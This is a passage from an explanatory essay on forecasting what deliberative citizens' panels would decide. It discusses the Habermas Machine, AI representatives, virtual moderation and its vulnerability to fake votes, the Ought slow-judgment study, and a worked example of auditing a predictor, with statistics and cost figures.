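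These shifts might have come from a political slant in the drafts. The researchers checked whether groups that saw more drafts on one side of a question moved further towards that side, and found no significant relationship. But this test could miss a slant that affected every group equally.

### What people endorse when they agree

Several critics object to making agreement the goal. According to *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026), Volpe argues that optimising for consensus may conflict with people's autonomy in discussion, and that Habermas never proposed steering deliberation towards consensus. Tessler and colleagues reply that a group statement can describe a range of opinions, and that people may endorse it as a fair account of an argument they have not settled.

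This reply makes it harder to treat the endorsement as a verdict. Suppose all five members approve of the statement "Some of us think 16-year-olds are ready to vote, while others would wait until 18." The machine has worked as intended, but a parliament deciding whether to lower the voting age would learn very little from the statement, or from a correct prediction that all five would endorse it. To give the parliament a verdict, the members would also have to vote on the policy.

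Palomo Hernández, whom the same paper discusses, argues that the choice of what to optimise and how to add up preferences already contains a view of what deliberation is for. The machine's predecessor shows how much can depend on that choice. Bakker and colleagues scored each draft with

W = [(1/n) Σ u_i^(1−α)]^(1/(1−α)),

where u_i is person i's predicted agreement and α is a number that the designers choose. When α is 0, W is the group's average. As α grows, W approaches the agreement of the least satisfied member. If one draft scores 7, 7, 7, 7 and 1, and another scores 5 from everyone, the average favours the first and concern for the least satisfied member favours the second. In practice, Bakker and colleagues found no reliable difference in people's ratings between the values of α they compared. The Habermas Machine uses rankings instead, so nobody gains influence by exaggerating. Four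 of the five people in this example would put the first draft higher, and it would win.

The machine's statements gave minority opinions at least proportional weight. People in the minority made up 29 per cent of their groups on average, and their opinions had a weight of 0.29 in the first statements and 0.36 in the revised ones. People's own positions still tended to move towards the majority's, as Sunstein's law would predict.

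The members also do not get to meet one another. *Democratic AI is Possible* (2024) calls the procedure a very controlled form of deliberation, and *Computation and Deliberation*, a Communications of the ACM blog post, argues that AI should support the human relationships in deliberation. In Dallas, getting to know one another seems to have helped change people's minds. Tessler and colleagues accept that trust and empathy may suffer. They add that the machine does not check facts, so ill-informed opinions can produce an ill-informed statement.

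Later studies have tested related systems but have not repeated the original experiment. *From Divergence to Consensus* (2025) had three off-the-shelf models write compromise proposals for people discussing sustainable development. All three led people to agreement, but ChatGPT's proposals stayed closer to the participants' initial positions than the other models' did. The study measured closeness by comparing the texts mathematically, and the paper acknowledges that this may not capture how far people agreed.

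### Standing in for people who are absent

Participants in the Habermas Machine still have to read and write, so human attention limits its use. *Habermolt* (2026) proposes to remove this limit by letting AI representatives deliberate on people's behalf.

Jarrett, Pîslar and colleagues (2025) tested part of this idea in *Language Agents as Digital Representatives in Collective Decision-Making*. They used data from 2,290 people in 1,662 discussions with the Habermas Machine. Each participant wrote an opinion as usual, and a language model replaced them only in writing their criticism of the group's draft.

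A representative does not have to write exactly what the person would have written. Jarrett and colleagues require only that it lead to an equally good outcome for the person:

E[Q(ω) | representative] = E[Q(ω) | person],

where ω is the group's final statement and Q(ω) is how much the members agree with it. This allows for differences in style that don't affect the result.

The researchers trained models on 1,828 of the participants and tested them on the other 462. Criticisms written by the trained models could replace one member's, or everyone's, with little or no loss in estimated agreement, while those written by untrained models caused a significant loss. Replacing one member's criticism is a fairly easy test, because the mediator tends to disregard an unusual criticism. On a separate measure, with another language model as the judge, the smaller untrained model's criticisms scored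 13 per cent below the real ones when they replaced one person's and 30 per cent below when they replaced the whole group's.

A model standing in for a participant can leave out the participant's reservations. In one example, a participant supported a wealth tax but warned that a severe one would drive rich people out of the country. The criticism that the smaller trained model generated on the participant's behalf was only that the draft captured the issue well. The larger one included the warning.

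A model produced the agreement scores and no human judged any of these outcomes, so the study used one set of predictions to check another. Jarrett and colleagues recommend validation by real people and say they intend the representatives for simulation, not for making decisions in people's place.

The models did best when they had the person's opinions and criticisms on other questions. Adding demographic details made hardly any difference, and models given only demographics and the current opinion did much worse. Sorensen, Mishra and colleagues (2025) also found, in *Value Profiles for Encoding Human Variation*, that descriptions of people's values help predict their judgments beyond what demographics can. A panel that hasn't been convened has no such statements. A predictor can still use polls and the records of earlier panels, but there are no panel members to correct its account of their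 views.

A simulated discussion may give the wrong result even when it starts from people's real answers. In *Language-model groups overstate consensus when replaying human deliberation on a reasoning task*, Shao (2026) replayed 100 human discussions of a logic puzzle with artificial agents, each starting from a real participant's first answer. Between 24 and 57 per cent of the human groups reached full consensus, depending on the scoring. About a fifth of the people never posted anything, while the agents almost always did. After Shao adjusted for such differences in two ways, the groups of agents still reached consensus 34 to 44 percentage points more often than the human groups. The result may not carry over to value questions, because the puzzle has a correct answer, though the Shin-Kori simulations also failed despite starting from real opinions.

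### Replacing a panel or extending one

A researcher can ask a small sample of real people and use a model to estimate what the rest would say, instead of simulating everyone. Gudiño, Grandi and Hidalgo tried this with data from Brazil's 2022 presidential election, in *Large Language Models (LLMs) as Agents for Augmented Democracy*. On a website, 267 volunteers had compared pairs of policies, such as curbing tax evasion and privatising more state-owned companies. The 67 policies came from the programmes of the two main candidates, Lula and Bolsonaro. On average, each volunteer compared about 33 of the more than 2,200 possible pairs, which gave 8,719 choices in total.

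The researchers trained language models on data from half of the volunteers and had them predict the choices of the other half from details such as age, education, location and political orientation. The best model, Llama 2, was right 76.7 per cent of the time, and GPT-3.5 Turbo was right 70.4 per cent of the time. The models generally did better than a baseline that assumes each person always prefers the policies of the candidate on their side of politics. That baseline is fairly easy to beat. A harder one would ignore the individual and always pick the policy that was more popular in the training data.

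For the collective result, Gudiño and colleagues treated the 267 volunteers as the whole population and drew random samples from it, such as one of 53 people. Adding the model's predictions to a sample gave a more accurate estimate of all 267 volunteers' preferences than the sample alone. Like the Shin-Kori personas, the Brazilian models had little information beyond demographics, but they had been trained on real answers to the same questions.

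Survey statistics offers a simple way to see why those answers help. Suppose that a model predicts everyone's vote and a random sample of people actually votes. One estimate of the population's support is

estimate = average prediction for everyone + average of (vote − prediction) in the sample.

If the model overstates support by 12 points throughout, the first term will be 12 points too high, but the second will be about −12 and cancel the error. If a simulation replaces the panel, there is no second term, so the error remains.

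The predictions also make the sample more informative. If they correlate with real votes at ρ, a well-fitted model can make n people about as informative as n/(1 − ρ²). With a correlation of 0.5, 53 people would be about as informative as 71. The gain is modest, and someone still has to recruit and brief the 53. Extending the sample with predictions also doesn't remove the effects of a particular moderator or group of witnesses.

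The Brazilian result is also limited as evidence about panels because the volunteers did not deliberate and were not a random sample of Brazilians. All the models predicted liberals better than conservatives, and graduates better than non-graduates. A random sample can correct the average error, but one drawn from a group of 53 may contain too few conservatives to correct the error for them precisely.

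The models were also predicting new people's answers about policies that were already in the training data. A stand-in for a panel usually has to predict answers to a new question from a population that others have already studied. The Habermas Machine offers some evidence about new questions, because Tessler and colleagues tested it successfully on topics they had left out of its training. But on those topics, too, the participants first wrote down their opinions.

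## Early attempts to predict costly judgments

The Habermas Machine's predictions can be checked against people's rankings within minutes, but a forecaster of citizens' assemblies would seldom have a verdict to check against. Between 2015 and 2019, several programmers and AI researchers worked on small versions of this problem. They tried to predict what a careful judge would decide on every item in a long list while asking the judge to look at only a few.

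### Virtual moderation

Ideally, a thoughtful moderator would read every comment on an online forum and decide whether to show or hide it. Large forums get too many comments for this, so many rank them by readers' votes instead, which lets a determined group bury comments it dislikes. *Crowdsourcing moderation without sacrificing quality* (2016), by the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano, proposes an alternative called virtual moderation. A trusted moderator judges a small number of comments, and a model learns to predict these judgments from users' votes. The model then shows or hides the remaining comments based on its predictions.

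Votes count in this scheme only as evidence of what the moderator would decide. If Alice usually upvotes comments that the moderator keeps, her upvote raises the predicted chance that the moderator would keep a new one. If Bob reliably upvotes comments that the moderator hides, his upvote lowers that chance, and his votes are as useful to the model as Alice's. Someone who votes at random has almost no influence on the prediction. The moderator corresponds to the panel and the votes to an opinion poll.

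Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the blockchain platform Ethereum, had described a similar scheme a year earlier in *Applications of Security Deposits and Prediction Markets You Might Not Have Thought About* (2015), using a betting market instead of a model. Each vote on a comment would be a bet on whether a panel of moderators would call it good, and the comment's author would have to place the first bet in its favour. The panel would vote on only 1 per cent of comments, and its vote would settle the bets on them. For the rest, the market price would only affect how prominently the site displayed them. Buterin wanted the panel to be large enough to make collusion with bettors impractical. Bets on a citizens' assembly would carry the same risk, since a member who had bet on a result would have a reason to vote for it.

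### Hostile voters

Christiano argued that hostile voters could do little damage to the model's predictions. His argument relies on a regret bound, a kind of guarantee from the mathematics of machine learning. For a fixed sequence of T comments that the moderator judges,

total error of the model ≤ total error of the best fixed weights + R(T).

The weights determine how much influence each user's votes have, and R(T), called the regret, grows more slowly than T. One possible set of weights gives every hostile user zero. The best weights do at least as well as these, so the model's average error can be only slightly higher than if someone had identified all the hostile users beforehand and ignored them. If R(T) were √T, for example, the average error would be at most 0.01 higher after 10,000 judged comments.

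The computer engineer Wei Dai found an attack that this guarantee doesn't prevent, and he returned to the problem in *Combining Prediction Technologies to Help Moderate Discussions* (2016). The attacker opens several fake accounts and posts many comments that the moderator is sure to hide. Each account votes on these comments in a fixed way, such as always upvoting or always downvoting, until the model associates the pattern of votes with hiding. The attacker then applies the same pattern to an opponent's comment, and the model hides that too.

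Suppose the attacker posts 200 junk comments and then buries one good one. The fake accounts helped the model recognise the junk, so it makes only one mistake in 201 comments. Without those accounts, it might have misjudged five junk comments. The attacker still succeeds in burying the good comment because the guarantee only covers the average over all comments.

Christiano accepted the point. He replied that fake votes alone can't hurt the predictions much on average, but that people who also write the comments can make prediction harder. He thought the worst case was no worse than before, because an attacker who can post unlimited junk can ruin a forum anyway. But the scheme would give people a new reason to post junk that is hard to detect. They might post so much that real users stopped voting on it, leaving the model with only fake votes to learn from. Dai suggested borrowing Buterin's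 opening bet, which works like a refundable deposit, and Christiano agreed that this would fix the problem.

A predictor of panels would be open to the same attack if it learned from anything interested parties can easily produce, such as public submissions. An industry could support the popular side on a hundred minor questions until the predictor treated its support as a sign that a panel would approve, then back the side it wanted on the one question it cared about. A good average Brier score would be little protection on that question.

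### Checking where forecasters disagree

Dai also proposed a different way to choose which comments the moderators review. A model would set the opening odds on each comment, and people who thought the model was wrong could bet against it. The moderators would then review the comments with the most disagreement, either between the model and the bettors or among the bettors.

In reply, Christiano suggested that the profit from traders' disagreement could pay for the review. Suppose one trader thinks the moderator has a 90 per cent chance of keeping a comment, and another thinks the chance is 40 per cent. A third person can give the sceptic 40 cents for a contract that pays a dollar if the moderator keeps the comment, then sell it to the believer for 90 cents. She gains 50 cents whatever the moderator decides. If the two traders will do this 40 times, the profit covers a $20 review. If nobody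 disagrees, the forum uses the market's estimate and saves the moderator's time.

Commenters on Dai's post objected that the scheme relied on enough people noticing a disputed comment, and that bettors could make money by influencing the moderators. Christiano was optimistic about the scheme in general but thought the second problem would be harder to deal with. The funding would also work badly for panels. If a panel cost $500,000, the same two traders would have to exchange a million contracts to pay for it, and few value questions would attract that much money.

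Disagreement among forecasters is also a poor way to find mistakes they all share, such as those the six models shared in the Shin-Kori simulation. Some checks therefore have to be chosen at random, even if disagreement determines the rest.

*Venire* (2024) selects cases by predicted disagreement among the judges instead. Its model predicts how contentious a moderation case in an online community will be and recommends the contentious ones for review by several moderators. Moderators expected the system to bring out disagreements they had been missing, and thought it could warn newcomers before they made a controversial ruling. This is a sensible way to make decisions on hard cases fairer, but those cases are poor tests of a forecaster because the judges' disagreement limits how accurate any forecast can be. A check is more useful when forecasters disagree, for example by giving 90 and 40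 per cent for the same verdict, because at least one of them has probably missed something.

Checking only what a model flags leaves another gap, because it measures false alarms but not the cases the model missed. *Measuring the Prevalence of Anti-Social Behavior in Online Communities* (2022) describes classifiers trained on comments that moderators of Reddit, a discussion site, had removed. Crowd workers then checked a sample of the comments the classifiers flagged. The gap mattered little here, because the classifiers had caught 99 per cent of known violations. A new predictor of panels would have no such record, so an auditor would also need to check some of the proposals it predicted panels would reject.

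### Fast and slow judgments

*Predicting Human Deliberative Judgments with Machine Learning* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and colleagues, 2018) applied the idea to deliberation more generally. The researchers, from Oxford University and the non-profit research organisation Ought, asked whether a model could predict people's slow, expensive judgments after training on a few of them and many quick ones.

One of the project's examples is a student looking for a video lecture. A lecture may seem useful after 30 seconds but turn out to be full of errors that take hours to find. A recommendation system trained on clicks and likes learns mostly from the 30-second impression. Owain Evans warned in *Predicting Slow Judgment*, his slides for a 2017 workshop, that optimising for such quick signals may work at first but will eventually lead away from what people would approve of on reflection. The project was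 partly about AI safety. One way to keep a powerful AI in line with human wishes is to have it imitate human decisions, but this is attractive only if it imitates careful decisions.

More than 800 volunteers gave over 25,000 judgments on two tasks, each time giving the probability that a statement was true. In one task, they solved estimation puzzles without looking anything up, such as whether a blue whale weighs less than 50,000 kilograms. In the other, they could search the web while judging claims by American politicians and commentators, for example that a congressman had voted to spend $3 billion on a jet engine nobody wanted. For each puzzle, they had 15 seconds to give a fast answer, another 60 seconds to revise it, and a further 180 seconds to reach a slow one. For each political claim, they had 30, 90 and 360 seconds.

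The model had to predict a person's slow answer, whether or not that answer was correct. To simulate conditions in which slow answers are hard to collect, the researchers hid most of them during training, leaving only about 3 per cent in the harshest condition. The table gives the mean squared error of several methods, with all the slow answers in the training data and with 3 per cent of them.

| | Political claims, all | Political claims, 3% | Puzzles, all | Puzzles, 3% |
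|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always predict 50% | 0.137 | 0.137 | 0.138 | 0.138 |
| Regression on other people's answers to the question | 0.123 | 0.127 | 0.098 | 0.114 |
| Matching people and questions by patterns in the answers | 0.124 | 0.127 | 0.102 | 0.112 |
| Predict the truth with certainty | 0.242 | 0.242 | 0.216 | 0.216 |
| Predict the usual answer to a true or a false statement | 0.112 | 0.112 | 0.111 | 0.111 |

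Only the last two methods had access to the correct answers. Among the others, the best had an error only 7 to 10 per cent lower than always predicting 50 per cent on the political claims, and 19 to 29 per cent lower on the puzzles. The regression did well using only what other people had said about the same question, ignoring the question's wording and who was answering. Evans and colleagues point out that such a method can't be extended to questions nobody has answered yet, and a forecast that replaces a panel is about such a question.

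Predicting with certainty that people would judge correctly did much worse than always predicting 50 per cent, because people were often unsure or wrong. Likewise, someone convinced that kidney payments are right should not be certain that a panel will approve them.

### When deliberation changes little

Evans and colleagues concluded that their dataset was a poor test of whether anyone can predict slow judgments. The slow answers were more accurate than the fast ones, but by less than the researchers had hoped. An earlier pilot had already suggested that the gain would be small for political claims, where the quickest judgments were right 56 per cent of the time and the slowest 65 per cent, against a base rate of 52 per cent. Only 5 to 12 per cent of answers crossed 50 per cent between one time limit and the next. Participants in the pilot also became more confident over time, and on the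 political claims their squared error tended to rise because their accuracy did not improve enough to justify that confidence.

Differences between people were also hard to tell from noise. When the researchers ranked volunteers by their accuracy on half of the answers and then checked the other half, they could not rule out that the best two-thirds were all equally skilled. Half the volunteers had answered five questions or fewer on each task. The questions varied widely in difficulty, with some that nearly everyone got right and others that misled most people. But each task had fewer than 2,500 questions, too few for the models of 2018 to learn from the wording which ones would be hard.

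The comparison also left out the simplest forecast, that a person's slow answer will match their fast one. For about four-fifths of the test items, the researchers had hidden the person's fast answer from the model. The results therefore don't show how well people's fast answers predict their slow ones, which corresponds to how well a panel's first survey predicts its verdict.

An auditor would have a similar problem with panels whose opinion hardly moves. Let μ be the shift that deliberation tends to produce on a question, in percentage points, and let σ be the standard deviation that chance adds to a single panel's result. The expected squared error of the no-change forecast is μ² + σ². A forecaster who knows μ exactly still has an error of σ². The largest share of the error that skill can remove is therefore

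μ² / (μ² + σ²).

If σ is 2 points, this share is 96 per cent for a shift of 10 points but half for a shift of 2 points. The 2.2-point shift at Shin-Kori was too small for even a perfect forecaster to show much skill. Success on a series of such panels would mostly show that the first surveys were good. It would not be evidence that the forecaster could have predicted the large shifts on immigration in Dallas.

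Evans and colleagues recommend tasks that need more thought and research, where each extra bit of work improves the answer slightly. An auditor could follow this advice by including unfamiliar and complicated questions, but must choose them before the panels vote, because keeping only the panels whose opinion moved would favour a forecaster who always predicted large shifts.

They also recommend collecting judgments that have no correct answer. They had tried this by asking researchers how useful particular machine-learning papers were for their own work, but too few people took part. The question they asked is closer to a value question than one about the weight of a whale.

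### Forecasting one researcher's verdicts

Gooen (2018), in *Prediction-Augmented Evaluation Systems*, named the general scheme and gave a simple example. Samantha is an excellent judge of research papers but has far too many to read. Other people give probability distributions for the scores she would assign to 100 papers, and at the end of the month she scores ten chosen at random. After several rounds, outsiders can see how accurate the forecasters are and how best to combine their forecasts.

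Random checks also allow each judgment to be more thorough. In Gooen's figures, a reviewer who used to spend four hours on a paper could spend 40, since reviewing ten papers for 40 hours each takes the same 400 hours as reviewing 100 for four hours each. Similarly, the organiser of a series of panels could convene fewer of them and let each meet for longer. Gooen lists moral judgments among the possible uses, for instance in self-driving cars, and expects the main difficulty to be getting people to agree on who should judge and how. He also considers letting the judge pick the forecasts that look most doubtful. That may be more efficient than a random draw, but forecasters might then concentrate on the items they expected the judge to pick.

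A small experiment in 2019 tested such a system on historical claims. According to the second part of *Amplifying generalist research via forecasting*, the judge was Elizabeth Van Nostrand, an independent researcher known for checking claims in non-fiction books. She chose ten claims from *The Unbound Prometheus*, a history of industrialisation in Western Europe. One was that Britain's legal climate before the Industrial Revolution had favoured industry more than continental Europe's had. She spent three minutes on a first estimate of how likely each claim was to be true. Nineteen people interested in forecasting then predicted what she would conclude after about 45 minutes of research. They didn't know which claims she would examine, and their pay depended on how far they improved on the group's combined forecast.

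The organisers drew eight of the ten claims at random, and Van Nostrand spent six hours on them. They gave her the sources that the forecasters had found but removed the forecasters' opinions and probabilities. She saw the forecasts only after reaching her own conclusions, none of which she then changed.

The organisers scored the forecasts with a logarithmic rule, under which zero is perfect. The combined forecast averaged −0.5, roughly the score for giving a 70 per cent probability to an event that then happens. Van Nostrand's own three-minute estimates averaged about −4, roughly the score for giving such an event a 5 per cent probability. A group of online crowd workers, whom the organisers added later, also scored about −4, but they spent less effort and nobody told them whose conclusions they were predicting.

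The gap between −0.5 and −4 probably overstates how much the forecasters knew about her conclusions. A logarithmic score heavily penalises a forecast that is too narrow, and averaging several people's distributions produces a wider one. The organisers suggest that much of the improvement may have come from this added uncertainty. Most of the improvement came with the first two forecasts on each claim, though one of the best forecasters was also often the first to answer.

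The organisers estimate that, even without counting their own time, asking the 19 forecasters about a claim cost 20 per cent more than asking Van Nostrand directly. This matters less for panels, because 19 forecasters would cost far less than a citizens' assembly.

Eight claims and one judge are very little evidence. Van Nostrand was also easier to forecast than a panel in one respect, because she had published many earlier evaluations that people could study. The forecasters' sources may also have influenced her. A panel would raise the same concern if its forecasters also supplied material for its briefing. To test her consistency, she researched two of the claims for another three hours each, and a week later she reread her notes on the others and answered again. The organisers found her highly consistent, but she could have remembered her first answers more easily than the online jurors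 with changed pseudonyms could.

The organisers accept that the results matter only to someone who trusts Van Nostrand's judgment. The same is true of a panel.

### Later work

No published study appears to have repeated either experiment with current language models. Ought's *Predicting Slow Judgments* reports that the web app used to collect the data has been discontinued. Later work has mostly used related methods for other purposes.

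*AutoEval Done Right* (2025) combines a few human labels with many AI-generated ones and uses the human labels to correct the AI's bias, much like the survey correction that would have helped the Brazilian study. It applies this method to votes on Chatbot Arena, among other data. On that website, people choose the better of two chatbot replies, which is the kind of quick judgment that Evans and colleagues wanted to get beyond. In Stanford AIMS Lab's *The Predictive AI Evaluation Competition at NeurIPS 2026*, entrants use partial observations to predict AI systems' results on untested items, rather than human verdicts. Buterin's betting scheme has also had successors. *Prediction markets for content curation DAOs* works out the odds and funding for bets on a group of moderators, and ForkLog's *Vitalik Buterin Proposes Merging DAOs and Prediction Markets to Support Creators* (2026) reports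 a new version for rewarding online creators.

A current model would probably do better on the 2018 tasks because it could use the meaning of the questions. Evans and colleagues tried language models, but the models overfit the small amount of data. On the political claims, a method that used only whether each statement was true and predicted the usual answer would have beaten every method without that information. But the fact-checkers' rulings and the volunteers' answers have been public for years, so a fair test would need new questions. For value questions, the model would have no known correct answers to start from, and would have to predict people's considered judgments from information about the people and the arguments.

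## A worked audit of a predictor

A predictor that replaces panels has to be shown to work on questions whose answers nobody knows yet. Suppose Canada's health ministry wants to use forecasts to settle several hundred value questions a year, such as whether to pay kidney donors, and first hires an independent auditor to check how good the forecasts are. The ministry's questions and results are imaginary, but the prices come from real panels.

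### The list and the seal

The ministry first lists every value question on which it expects to want a forecast in the coming year, 400 in total. For each one it makes the same six choices as for the kidney question, and most use the same panel of 200 adults and two weekends of discussion. The list has to be final before anyone sees a forecast, because otherwise the predictor's owner could remove awkward questions from the audit.

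The ministry then commissions an ordinary opinion poll on all 400 questions. The predictor receives the results, and the auditor uses the same results for the no-change forecast, so both start from the same information. To turn a poll result into a probability, the auditor assumes that a panel's final share of yes votes will differ from the poll with a standard deviation of 8 points. If s per cent support a proposal in the poll, the no-change forecast of a majority is

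P(yes) = Φ((s − 50)/8),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Support of 58 per cent gives 0.84.

The 8-point figure is a guess. Business Wire's *500 Person “America Room” Deliberative Polling Experiment* lists changes from the weekend in Dallas, and seven of them average 12.7 points, but press releases highlight striking changes. Stanford CDDRL found that support for changing the election rules rose 7 points at the Korean panel on electoral reform, while the Shin-Kori panel moved by only 2.2 points.

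Next, the predictor produces its 400 probabilities. The auditor saves them in a file and publishes the file's cryptographic hash, a short string computed from the contents. Changing a single digit would produce a different string, so nobody can revise the file unnoticed. A day later, the winning numbers of a public lottery determine which ten questions go to real panels. The ministry may open the other 390 forecasts and start using them, while the ten stay sealed until their panels have voted. The organisers also ask panel members not to put the question to a chatbot before they vote, though they can't really enforce this.

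### Ten verdicts

These are the results of the ten panels. The last two columns give the squared errors.

| Proposal | Poll | No-change forecast | Predictor | Panel's yes vote | Error, no-change | Error, predictor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pay living kidney donors a fixed sum | 46% | 0.31 | 0.35 | 43% | 0.10 | 0.12 |
| Tax sugary drinks | 58% | 0.84 | 0.75 | 62% | 0.03 | 0.06 |
| Let 16-year-olds get vaccinated without a parent's consent | 52% | 0.60 | 0.85 | 61% | 0.16 | 0.02 |
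| Give younger patients priority for scarce intensive-care beds | 55% | 0.73 | 0.30 | 41% | 0.53 | 0.09 |
| Publish each surgeon's death rate | 74% | 1.00 | 0.70 | 57% | 0.00 | 0.09 |
| Charge patients who miss appointments | 60% | 0.89 | 0.55 | 46% | 0.79 | 0.30 |
| Sell anonymised records to drug companies | 34% | 0.02 | 0.20 | 48% | 0.00 | 0.04 |
| Fund a $200,000 drug that adds three months of life | 62% | 0.93 | 0.60 | 52% | 0.00 | 0.16 |
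| Ban flavoured vapes | 66% | 0.98 | 0.95 | 70% | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Tell patients when an AI has read their scans | 80% | 1.00 | 0.97 | 85% | 0.00 | 0.00 |

The predictor's Brier score is 0.09, better than the no-change forecast's 0.16, but the no-change forecast was more accurate on seven of the ten questions. Most of the predictor's lead comes from the questions on intensive-care beds and missed appointments, where opinion crossed 50 per cent after the poll. On missed appointments, the predictor also gave the wrong outcome the higher probability, but it was less confident than the no-change forecast.

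The lead averages 0.072 per question, with a standard error of 0.070. If the predictor were no better than the poll, a lead this large would occur by chance roughly one time in six. With the same average and spread, the auditor would need about 38 panels for the lead to reach two standard errors.

A badly chosen baseline can also make a predictor look better than it is. The ten panels moved by 10.6 points (root mean square), so the no-change forecast, which assumed 8 points, was slightly overconfident. Using 10.6 improves its score only from 0.161 to 0.153, which is still worse than the predictor's 0.09. Some of that 0.09 comes from the noise ceiling rather than from a lack of skill.

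### What the lottery guarantees

Let b_i be the squared error that the predictor would get on question i if the ministry convened that panel. The ministry wants to know the average of b_i over all N questions, but observes it for only n of them. Because the lottery gives every question the same chance, n/N, of selection, the expected average over the drawn questions is

E[(1/n) Σ_drawn b_i] = (1/n) Σ_all (n/N) b_i = (1/N) Σ_all b_i.

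The sample average is therefore an unbiased estimate of the average for the whole list, even if the questions differ widely and the predictor is better at some than others. The average from any one sample can still be far from the true average, and here the standard error on the predictor's lead is as large as the lead.

A question outside the list had no chance of selection and does not appear in the sum, so the ten verdicts guarantee nothing about it. They may still be suggestive, and it is reasonable to trust this predictor more on a 401st Canadian health question than on one about Canadian defence policy or Japanese health policy. But that trust depends on a judgment about how similar the questions are, which the lottery does not support.

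Panels that lose too many members can invalidate the guarantee. Under the rules of the kidney example, a question is void if fewer than 150 members stay to the end. If people drop out more often from panels on distressing subjects, the remaining sample of questions will contain too few on those subjects, where the predictor may be least accurate. The auditor should recruit a new panel for a void question instead of replacing the question.

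The questions don't need equal chances of selection, as long as no chance is zero and the auditor corrects for the differences. Suppose 40 of the 400 questions could lead to deaths if the ministry followed a bad forecast. The auditor could convene panels on five questions drawn from those 40 and five from the other 360. In a plain average, the dangerous questions would then make up half the score, though they are a tenth of the list. The correct estimate multiplies their average score by 0.1 and the others' by 0.9, then adds the two. More generally, each drawn question gets a weight of one divided by its chance of selection. The same correction is needed if the auditor checks more often where forecasters disagree.

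### What a clean record proves

Officials may care more about how often the forecast names the wrong side than about its Brier score. If the error rate over the list is e, the chance of n independent audits without a single wrong verdict is (1 − e)^n. The highest error rate that would still produce a clean record 5 per cent of the time is

e = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

The 95 per cent upper bound on the predictor's rate of wrong verdicts is 26 per cent after 10 clean audits, 9.5 per cent after 30 and 4.9 per cent after 60. Three divided by the number of audits is a good approximation. The auditor would need 299 clean audits to get the bound below 1 per cent. The ministry's predictor got one verdict wrong in ten audits, on missed appointments, which raises its bound from 26 to 39 per cent.

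These bounds look worse next to the no-change forecast. Participedia's *1996 United States National Issues Convention Deliberative Poll* (2016) describes a weekend of deliberation by 459 Americans in Austin, Texas. Majority opinion changed sides on 7 of the 81 survey items, so the no-change forecast would have named the right side on 91 per cent of them. If that rate were typical, a new predictor would need 34 clean audits in a row before the auditor could say with 95 per cent confidence that it erred less often than the no-change forecast. With ten panels, there would be a 40 per cent chance that no majority changed sides, in which case the predictor could not beat the no-change forecast at naming the right side.

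### Many questions in one panel

An obvious way to test a predictor with fewer panels is to ask each panel more questions. The participants in Dallas answered 47 policy questions in one weekend. Helena's *America in One Room* lists nine on immigration, eight on the environment, and ten each on health care, the economy and foreign policy. Five such panels would test 235 forecasts.

But the errors on those forecasts are not independent. A predictor that underestimates how far Republicans will soften on immigration will miss in the same direction on several of the nine immigration questions. The same people, moderators and news also affect all 47 answers. If errors within a panel have a correlation of ρ, then k panels with m questions each are worth about

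km / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

independent questions. With a correlation of 0.2, the five panels are worth 235/10.2, or about 23. A clean record on 235 independent questions would put the upper bound on the error rate at 1.3 per cent. On the equivalent of 23, it is about 12 per cent.

At this correlation, a panel is worth at most five independent questions, however many its members answer. The first ten are worth 3.6, and the other 37 add only one more. It is better to give each panel a few questions on different subjects and spend the remaining time on discussion.

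Nobody has measured the correlation for forecasts of panels, and the result depends heavily on it. The same 235 answers would count as about 71 independent answers at a correlation of 0.05 and about 10 at 0.5. An auditor can estimate the correlation from the panels, though five panels would give only a very rough estimate.

### What the panels would cost

Recent assemblies in North America have cost a few hundred thousand dollars each. New America's *Dollars for Democracy* (2025) describes one in British Columbia that had a budget of C$750,000 to consider whether to merge the municipalities of Victoria and Saanich. One in Petaluma, California, met for five weekends and cost US$450,000. Fort Collins, Colorado, budgeted US$150,000 for its assembly, but private money, help from non-profits and volunteers' time brought the value closer to half a million.

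Involve's *How much does a citizens' assembly cost?* gives a range of £150,000 to £750,000 for an assembly in Britain. The number of members accounts for little of this. Involve's *Frequently asked questions* gives an indicative budget of £20,000 to £30,000 for recruiting and rewarding the participants in a local assembly of about 50 people, at most a fifth of the cost of the cheapest assembly in that range. A bigger panel also needs more rooms and moderators, but an auditor can often add members to a panel, and so get a less noisy verdict, for much less than the price of another panel.

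National assemblies cost more. According to Oireachtas' *Dáil Éireann debate. Question 3* (2025), Ireland spent €1.64 million on its assembly on drug use and €1.50 million on the one on gender equality. The assembly of 2016 to 2018 cost €2.05 million, or about €410,000 for each of its five topics, which included abortion. An audit panel could do without most of that assembly's publicity. Oireachtas records show that, up to June 2018, it spent €249,000 on broadcasting, media services and photography, more than the €218,000 it spent on members' travel and other expenses.

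Flying people across a large country is the most expensive option. Participedia gives two figures for the cost of the Austin convention, $3.5 million and $4 million, in 1996 dollars. For Dallas, Helena covered flights, hotel rooms, meals and a fee for each of 523 people.

The table gives the cost of audits of three sizes, with one panel for each question. The second row repeats the bound on the error rate that applies if every verdict matches the forecast.

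| | One panel | 10 panels | 30 panels | 60 panels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Upper bound on the error rate | – | 26% | 9.5% | 4.9% |
| Cheapest British assembly | £150,000 | £1.5m | £4.5m | £9m |
| Petaluma | US$450,000 | US$4.5m | US$13.5m | US$27m |
| Victoria and Saanich | C$750,000 | C$7.5m | C$22.5m | C$45m |
| Irish assembly on drug use | €1.64m | €16.4m | €49.3m | €98.5m |
| Austin convention, 1996 | US$3.5m | US$35m | US$105m | US$210m |

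At the British Columbian price, the ministry's ten panels cost C$7.5 million. Confirming the predictor's lead would take 38 panels and cost C$28.5 million, which is a lot for a single ministry but not for a government that plans to use the predictor across all its departments. Putting all 400 questions to real panels would cost C$300 million.

Audits also take time. Claudia Chwalisz's review of deliberative processes for the OECD found that panels met for an average of 3.7 full days over 6.6 weeks. Panels can meet in parallel, but preparation is slow, and Helena's weekly planning calls for Dallas lasted more than a year. By the time the ministry has its ten verdicts, the predictor's makers may well have replaced the version that made the forecasts. The auditor can't simply give the new version the same ten questions, because it may have had access to the panels' votes.

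Moderators are one of the costs that technology might reduce. *The Challenge of Scaling Deliberation* tests whether an online, AI-assisted moderator can produce some of the effects of face-to-face deliberative polls. If it can, an auditor could afford many more panels. But each forecast is about a panel run under a particular protocol, so a ministry that has sealed forecasts about panels meeting for two weekends in a hotel cannot check them with panels that meet for one evening by video call.

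### The best-looking option

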